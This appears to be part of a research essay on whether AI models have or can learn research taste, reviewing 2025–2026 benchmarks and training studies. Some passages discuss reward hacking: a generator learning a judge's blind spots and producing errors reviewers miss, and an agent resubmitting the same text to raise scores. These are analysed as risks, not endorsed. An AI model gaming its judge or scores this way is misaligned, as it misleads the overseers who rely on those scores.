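Hamming and Africa both think the hardest judgment is deciding what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about models, finding that agents explore similar directions to human communities but rarely arrive at the same concrete approaches.

Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them propose new research. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers people published in those fields in 2026. Since human researchers seldom have identical ideas either, the team also compared the 2026 papers with one another to set a human baseline. On average, the agents scored 26% of that baseline on matching the literature the 2026 papers cited and 18% on matching their ideas. Adding more agents helped only slightly.

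The finding about directions comes from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one field, automated research. Zhong and colleagues labelled each agent proposal and human paper with a task and a method. Agents that had an assigned topic and could read one another's proposals covered nearly all of the tasks and methods in the human papers but only about half of the task-method combinations, and hardly any of their approaches matched those in the papers.

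One example concerns world models, which predict how an environment will change. Human researchers and an agent both looked for a way to adapt such a model to new conditions without losing what it had already learned. In their paper, the researchers trained a small addition to the network. The agent proposed leaving the network unchanged and having it look up stored observations.

But the directions in this analysis are broad topics, and the more detailed comparison of ideas weakens the contrast between directions and approaches. The table shows the share of human papers that had a match in the automated research when agents were assigned topics.

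| Compared with | Same specific problem | Same concrete approach |
|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposals | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout proposals | 5.3% | 1.6% |

DeepSeek's results fit the conclusion, at 18% of the human level on problems and 10% on approaches, but Llama's don't, at 28% and 35%. Both models were also far below the human level on specific problems, so when they found the right topic, they didn't necessarily find the same questions within it.

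Zhong and colleagues say they measure taste only descriptively, by whether agents' ideas match human papers, which doesn't establish that the ideas are good. Llama matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. To assess quality directly, 11 reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71, but they were only 4 points apart in presentation. Proposals with no human counterpart averaged 47 for expected success, so there is little sign that the agents had found good ideas that people had overlooked.

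This comparison favours the papers, because researchers had already tried the ideas in them and could drop those that failed. The reviewers also correctly labelled 86% of the agents' work as AI-generated, though they gave 39% of the papers the same label.

The lack of feedback might explain much of the agents' weakness at proposing approaches. A published approach usually follows several failed attempts, while these agents had to write a proposal without running anything. In TasteVal, where models did get feedback, the best ones chose approaches more efficiently than the experts.

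IdeaTaste is also weak evidence against the view that problem selection is the hard part. None of its four fields is alignment, and all of them have large literatures that show which tasks researchers consider worthwhile. Africa is most concerned about problems that nobody has yet formulated precisely, where an agent has no established list of questions to draw on. Hamming thought most scientists worked on unimportant problems, and a model that perfectly predicted what a field would do next would repeat that field's mistakes.

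Models also seem to propose a narrower range of contributions than human researchers do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), models received the earlier work that real papers built on and proposed new research ideas. Their ideas mostly connected or combined existing work, while the human papers were more varied. This could be a serious limitation in alignment, a young field that still needs new questions.

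### Noise, or several kinds of taste

When experts agree barely more often than chance, it is tempting to conclude that there is nothing to measure. But low agreement can also hide real skill. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher recognizes it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

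a = q² + (1 − q)²

If two researchers agree 53% of the time, each is right 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% would mean each is right 80% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean 87%. Under these assumptions, a majority of 25 researchers who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. The labels in TASTE would sometimes be wrong, so even a perfect judge would score only about 87%.

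These figures may be too optimistic. Agreement of 53% on a few hundred comparisons is statistically hard to distinguish from 50%. If the true rate were 50%, there would be no skill to measure, and asking more people wouldn't help. Researchers can also make the same mistake for the same reason, which raises their agreement without making them right more often.

The causes of disagreement suggest that it is only partly noise. Misreadings are noise, and more care would reduce them. But two researchers with excellent judgment could rank the faithfulness proposal differently because one expects models to scheme soon and the other worries mainly about misuse. Averaging their scores would produce a number that represents neither view.

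Researchers could score the same proposals again a few months later to help separate noise from differences in taste. If they disagree with their earlier scores as often as they disagree with colleagues, the main problem is noise, and more time, discussion and reviewers should help. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they have different tastes, and a benchmark should keep those tastes separate.

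Taste can still be measured despite low agreement, but the low agreement is a good reason to stop using a single score. An experiment can test whether a technique will generalize, and a literature search can show whether somebody has already done the work. Researchers could test models on both questions without relying on anyone's overall preference. No experiment or search can settle how much an answer would matter for safety, and on this question the models' judgments in TASTE had little in common with the researchers'. A benchmark can still measure how well a model predicts people's opinions on that question, provided it is clear whose opinions they are.

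## Whether research taste can be learned from feedback

A model that scores poorly on a benchmark of research taste today might improve with training. People get better at choosing and interpreting experiments over a career, which raises the questions of how they learn and whether a model could learn in a similar way.

### How people acquire taste

In *My Research Process*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2025) argues that people acquire research taste through deliberate practice, feedback and mentors. He advises beginners to start with the skills that give quick feedback. A mentor speeds up learning because a student can predict what the mentor will think of an idea, hear the mentor's actual opinion and work out why the two differ, without running the experiment.

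In the first of Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*, the researcher writes down a list of ideas and asks a respected mentor to rate each one. Olah accepts that a rating is usually less reliable feedback than the result of carrying out the idea, but a researcher can get orders of magnitude more ratings than results.

Some rough arithmetic shows when this is a good trade. Suppose each verdict on an idea is either right or wrong, and is right with probability q. If the errors are independent, the number of verdicts needed to learn as much as from one perfect verdict is roughly

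N = 1 / (2q − 1)²

The researchers' agreement in TASTE before discussion implies that a rating is right 62% of the time (q = 0.62). At that accuracy, about 17 ratings are worth one perfect verdict (N ≈ 17). Fifty ratings would then be worth about three perfect verdicts, as many as a researcher gets in a year of four-month projects.

This overstates the value of the mentor's ratings, because the mentor's errors probably aren't independent, so more ratings from the same person won't correct a mistaken theory. A project's result is also an imperfect measure of the idea behind it, since a good idea can fail because of a bug.

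### How fast the verdicts arrive

The next table compares feedback rates. The mentor's 20 ratings a week and the three years in the last row are assumptions.

| Source of feedback | Wait | Verdicts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute training run on one processor | 30 minutes | 17,520 |
| Mentor who rates 20 ideas a week | Up to a week | 1,040 |
| Four-month project | 4 months | 3 |
| Finding out whether a problem was worth choosing | 3 years | 0.33 |

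A processor that runs all day produces up to 48 results, so an agent could see more results in two hours than a researcher with four-month projects sees in a year. But these results give feedback on experimental taste, not problem selection. A training run can show that one way of filtering the data beats another, but not whether anyone needed the model. If feedback on problem selection came once every three years, a person would get it about 13 times in a forty-year career, and the field would have changed a great deal between the first and the last.

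Running projects in parallel only partly solves the problem of slow feedback. A laboratory with agents could run 100 four-month projects at a time and get feedback on 300 a year, but it would have to choose the first 100 before learning anything from them. Someone would also have to judge all 300 finished projects.

People can benefit from faster experiments too. A beginner who has agents run five small experiments each working day, and writes down a prediction for each, would check more than 1,000 predictions in a year.

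A model can also learn from past choices by people and other agents, because the consequences are already known. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 trained models on different records of such choices.

| What the model learned to predict | Before training | After training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers had more citations | 69.7% | 82.7% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Which of four tiers of journal published a management study | About 25% | 59.2% | 41.6% (majority vote of experts) |
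| Which of two ideas did better on benchmarks | 51.9% | 77.0% | Near chance (o3) |
| Which of two directions led to a better result | 30.0% | 47.9% | 56.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

In the three rows with two options, a correct answer counted only if the model chose it with the options in both orders. Random answering would therefore score 25% in every row, but a model that consistently chose the same option in both orders could score about 50% in these three rows without any skill at the task.

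### Learning from citations

For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model read both papers' titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one paper.

They trained it by reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model makes several attempts and gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

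Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, so that pair provides no training signal.

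The trained judge also improved on tests it hadn't trained for. Its accuracy on papers from 2025 rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, and its accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions had better review scores rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics.

Models did much worse on TastyBench, but they had to rank papers that were all at least somewhat successful, while Tong and colleagues chose pairs with a large difference in citations. A research team that has already discarded its weak ideas needs the harder skill of ranking the promising ones that remain.

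Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After training, three other language models preferred the generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out any of the ideas.

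### Learning from journal decisions

Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on who wrote the paper. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses publication decisions instead. Individual reviewers barely agree, but journals combine so many of their judgments that the published record might still contain a pattern worth learning.

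Models were trained to sort short pitches of published articles into four tiers, based on the standing of the journal that published each article. Each pitch gave the article's research question and theory but left out its methods, results, authors and journal. The models for the field of management had 4,479 examples. Training the smallest commercial model cost about $10 per field.

The management test used 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members also rated the pitches, and each pitch received about three ratings. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches where the vote wasn't tied. The best trained model scored 59.2%, while 11 leading models averaged 31.1%. In the seven other social sciences, the best trained models scored between 55.0% and 85.5%.

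The comparison with experts makes the difference in taste look larger than it probably is. An expert could rank the pitches well but set the cutoff between "strong" and "fair" differently from the journals. The experts agreed much more on the order of the pitches than on their exact tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, their trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, the untrained version 76.0% and GPT-5.2 78.7%. Training therefore improved the ranking somewhat, but much of what the model learned was where journals set the cutoffs between tiers.

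The trained models' confidence was also a good indicator of whether they were right. They averaged 94.6% accuracy across the eight fields on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues propose using the models to sort these clear cases so that reviewers can focus on the rest.

### Learning from which idea worked

Citations and journals don't directly show whether an idea works. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used pairs of methods that researchers had compared in the same paper, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it an agent that searched older papers for related results. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data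 ended.

On 45 pairs in language processing, the system got 29 right, and the majority vote of the five researchers who judged each pair got 22. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The system also predicted whether each of 33 unpublished ideas would beat an existing method, and it was right 21 times. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

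This was an early result, and the models without special training dated from early 2025. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extended the approach with a larger training set built from public leaderboards, and found that small trained models matched or beat the leading general ones. The advantage from special training may therefore have shrunk, although the tests differ. The paper covers only language processing and doesn't yet show whether the predictions help anyone choose better projects.

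### Learning from forks in recorded work

A researcher makes many decisions after choosing an idea, and agents now leave detailed records of the decisions they make. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched these records for points where an agent could have gone in two directions, one of which later turned out better. Some of these points came from two attempts at the same task that diverged, with one succeeding and the other failing. The others came from single attempts in which an agent took a wrong direction, hit a failure and then recovered.

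Pan and colleagues removed questions with an obvious answer or an unclear outcome, which left 502, with 390 about software engineering and 112 about machine-learning research. For each question, a model sees the record up to a decision point and chooses a direction. The most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7% across the two domains, and more thinking didn't help the models they tested at several effort levels. Average accuracy across 14 models was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but 21.0% when the evidence for the better direction took more work to uncover.

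Pan and colleagues then trained a model on the engineering forks. Giving it just the right answer to each question might lead it to memorize the answers, so they used a teacher and a student that began as the same model. The teacher also saw a description of the direction that had worked, and wrote out reasoning that led to it. The student saw only the original question and learned to give each word of that reasoning the probability the teacher gave it. The penalty at each step was

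D = Σ p_teacher(w) × log(p_teacher(w) / p_student(w))

where the sum runs over every possible next word w. The penalty is large when the teacher considers a word likely and the student doesn't.

On tasks it hadn't trained on, the student's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. With each order of the options scored separately, it rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. The 42.7% starting figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because unreadable answers count as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give readable answers.

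The student's advice also helped an agent with 41 new programming tasks. The agent solved 14.6% of them without help, 33.7% with the student's advice and 39.0% with perfect advice. But the advice covered decision points that Pan and colleagues had already found in earlier attempts at the same tasks. Someone starting a new research project has no list of the decisions that will matter. Pan and colleagues also didn't test whether training on engineering improved decisions about research.

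### What these signals would teach an alignment researcher

A model trained on citations would learn what attracts attention. In one explanation, the judge trained by Tong and colleagues predicted that a paper on optimization would be cited more because its topic was likely to last. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it has little bearing on how much an alignment team needs a research question answered.

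Journals reward work that fits a field's conventions. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias toward incremental work and dominant theories, which would be a serious fault in alignment, where precise questions are still lacking. Alignment also has no settled ranking of journals, and much of its research appears on forums and company websites. A model trained on another field wouldn't be a good replacement, since the models trained on management averaged only 32.4% to 37.9% in the seven other fields, not far above the leading untrained models.

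Standards also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent test, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. Alignment researchers study systems that change every few months, so a model trained to judge their work might go out of date sooner.

Outcome scores are much closer to what an experimenter wants, and alignment research already has some. Chen and colleagues' agents tested 221 methods for reducing sycophancy, which form 24,310 overlapping pairs that could be used to train a judge. But these runs are so cheap that a team can test a method instead of predicting its result. Predictions would save much more on experiments that cost half a million dollars, but there are very few past results from those to learn from. The judge's value would therefore depend on whether what it learned from small experiments held for large ones.

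Records of agents' work could provide alignment examples with little extra effort, as long as the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. In the Arcadia blog post task, for example, a program that used only the scores could label resubmitting the same text as a better direction than collecting real data.

A laboratory could also pay experts for their preferences and train a model on them. Showing models a few example preferences gave mixed results in TASTE, but Gong and colleagues improved their models by training on thousands of labels after detailed instructions had failed. TASTE's scoring and discussion took about one researcher-hour for each final comparison. Collecting 4,000 comparisons would take one person about two years of work and cost $600,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed. A large laboratory could afford that, but the model would learn the priorities of the researchers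 the laboratory hired.

### When the generator learns the judge's mistakes

A judge that is usually right may still be a poor source of reward for training an idea generator. Suppose one idea in 1,000 has a feature that makes the judge give it the top score regardless of quality. The chance that a set of ideas contains at least one of these is 1% for 10 ideas, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.9% for 10,000. A researcher who uses the judge to rank ten ideas will rarely notice the fault. Training can involve far more ideas. With 4,000 starting papers, as in the experiment by Tong and colleagues, and eight ideas for each, one pass would produce 32,000. If high scores are rewarded, the generator will probably come across the feature and then produce more ideas that have it.

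Their results don't rule out this problem. When they trained the generator with an untrained language model as the judge, its ideas still beat the original version's 73.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% when they used the trained judge. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on learning from citations. The untrained judge may already have been somewhat able to recognize good ideas, or the generator may have learned to write in a way that language models rate highly. Since language models also did the final scoring, the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

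Running a sample of ideas from before and after training would help separate them. Kanke's agents completed almost every small experiment they attempted, so this check is now practical for ideas that need only small experiments. For ideas about future systems, there may be no experiment to run, and the generator could learn to produce exactly the errors that human reviewers miss.

It is also hard to find out why a trained judge prefers an idea. Wen, Si and colleagues describe their system as a black box, and training it to explain its reasoning before answering removed the whole improvement. Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning with written reasoning and reached 40.3%, well below the simple models trained on labels. Tong and colleagues succeeded with written reasoning, but they had more than 100 times as many examples. An alignment team with a few thousand examples might therefore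 have to choose between a more accurate judge and one whose reasons people can examine.

### Feedback on arguments

Some questions in alignment have no result that would settle them, such as whether a fall in a deception score is good evidence that a model is safe. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) propose rating the arguments about such questions instead of the conclusions. People who disagree about free will can often agree that a particular objection is strong or that it misses the point.

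Each item in their dataset has a short text that defends a position, a critique of it, and ratings from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how much the position depends on the point the critique attacks, and strength measures how well the attack succeeds. Raters also score correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and overall quality.

In one example, the position is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three raters gave this critique 0 to 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what she believes. The second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, and a critique making this point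 received 0.95 to 1. Claude Opus 4 wrongly accepted the first critique and gave it 0.9 for strength.

To turn such a mistake into a training signal, a developer needs a measure of its size. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula from the dataset's creators. For critiques that are reasonably clear, the loss is

L = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δirrelevant material| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

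where Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the person's. Centrality and strength appear as a product because raters can reasonably disagree about which of the two a fault belongs to. In the Aunt Dahlia example, the main rater gave strength, correctness and overall quality a score of 0, while Opus 4 gave correctness 1.0. If its overall rating was 0.9 and its other ratings matched hers, the loss would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, where 0 is a perfect match.

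The dataset now has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, including some on AI safety. Its raters agree with one another much more than models agree with them. By contrast, agreement about research proposals in TASTE was hardly better than chance before discussion. One likely reason is that most of what matters about an argument is on the page, while judging a proposal also requires guessing how the experiment will turn out. The dataset's ratings are therefore better suited to teaching a model to interpret results than to choose which project to fund.

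These ratings also have weaknesses as a reward. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could learn her particular views. Cooper and colleagues also warn that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. A judge could score well by recognizing the researchers' style, and a generator trained on that judge could learn to write long critiques in that style without making better arguments.

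### Whether judgment carries over from checkable problems

Optimists can reply that a model doesn't need feedback on every kind of problem. Over thousands of scored experiments, a model will often be wrong because it trusted a single lucky run or overlooked a confound. If it learns to look for these mistakes, the habit should also help it interpret an honesty test that has no correct answer. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, explains that its author once thought taste would be very hard to train because reliable examples were so scarce, but changed their mind after models improved on Anthropic's test of choosing what to do next in a research session.

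The training studies support a limited version of this reply. Judgment carried over from citations to review scores, from older papers to newer ones, and from some programming tasks to others. In these cases the training and test tasks were fairly similar, since citations and review scores both measure what researchers approve of. Transfer between social sciences was weak, which suggests that judgment may carry over less well when the tasks differ more, although the largest trained model lost less accuracy in other fields than the smallest did.

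The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Redwood Research built in collaboration with Anthropic, gives broader evidence. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well models reason about questions that experiments can't easily settle. The rated arguments count for 60% of the score. Consistency tests, such as whether a model ever gives a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone, count for 20%. Multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, count for the other 20%.

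In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. A perfect model would score about 91, because noise in the human ratings limits that part, which is 60% of the index, to about 85 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Developers rely heavily on checkable problems in training, so we would expect this improvement if judgment carried over from them. But developers also train on human preferences and ever more text, and the index can't show which of these helped.

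Progress on its parts has been uneven. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, but the best scores on the rated arguments are still well below their ceiling. Because the decision theory questions have right answers, this is some evidence that skill on such questions only partly carries over to the rated arguments. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on the rated arguments in about a year.

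Even then, a model that judges arguments well might not judge research well. Opus 5 leads the index but scored close to chance on TASTE. The two tests may measure different abilities, but TASTE is too small and too sensitive to wording to rank models reliably.

A more direct test would train one model only on research choices with known outcomes and compare its judgment on fuzzy problems before and after. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* already uses the rated arguments to test whether training a model to be cautious about risk also changes how it judges arguments. Researchers could run the same test on a model trained on pairs of experiments, and add new safety proposals that experts had compared. A control model given the same amount of training on unrelated problems would show whether any change came from learning from research outcomes.
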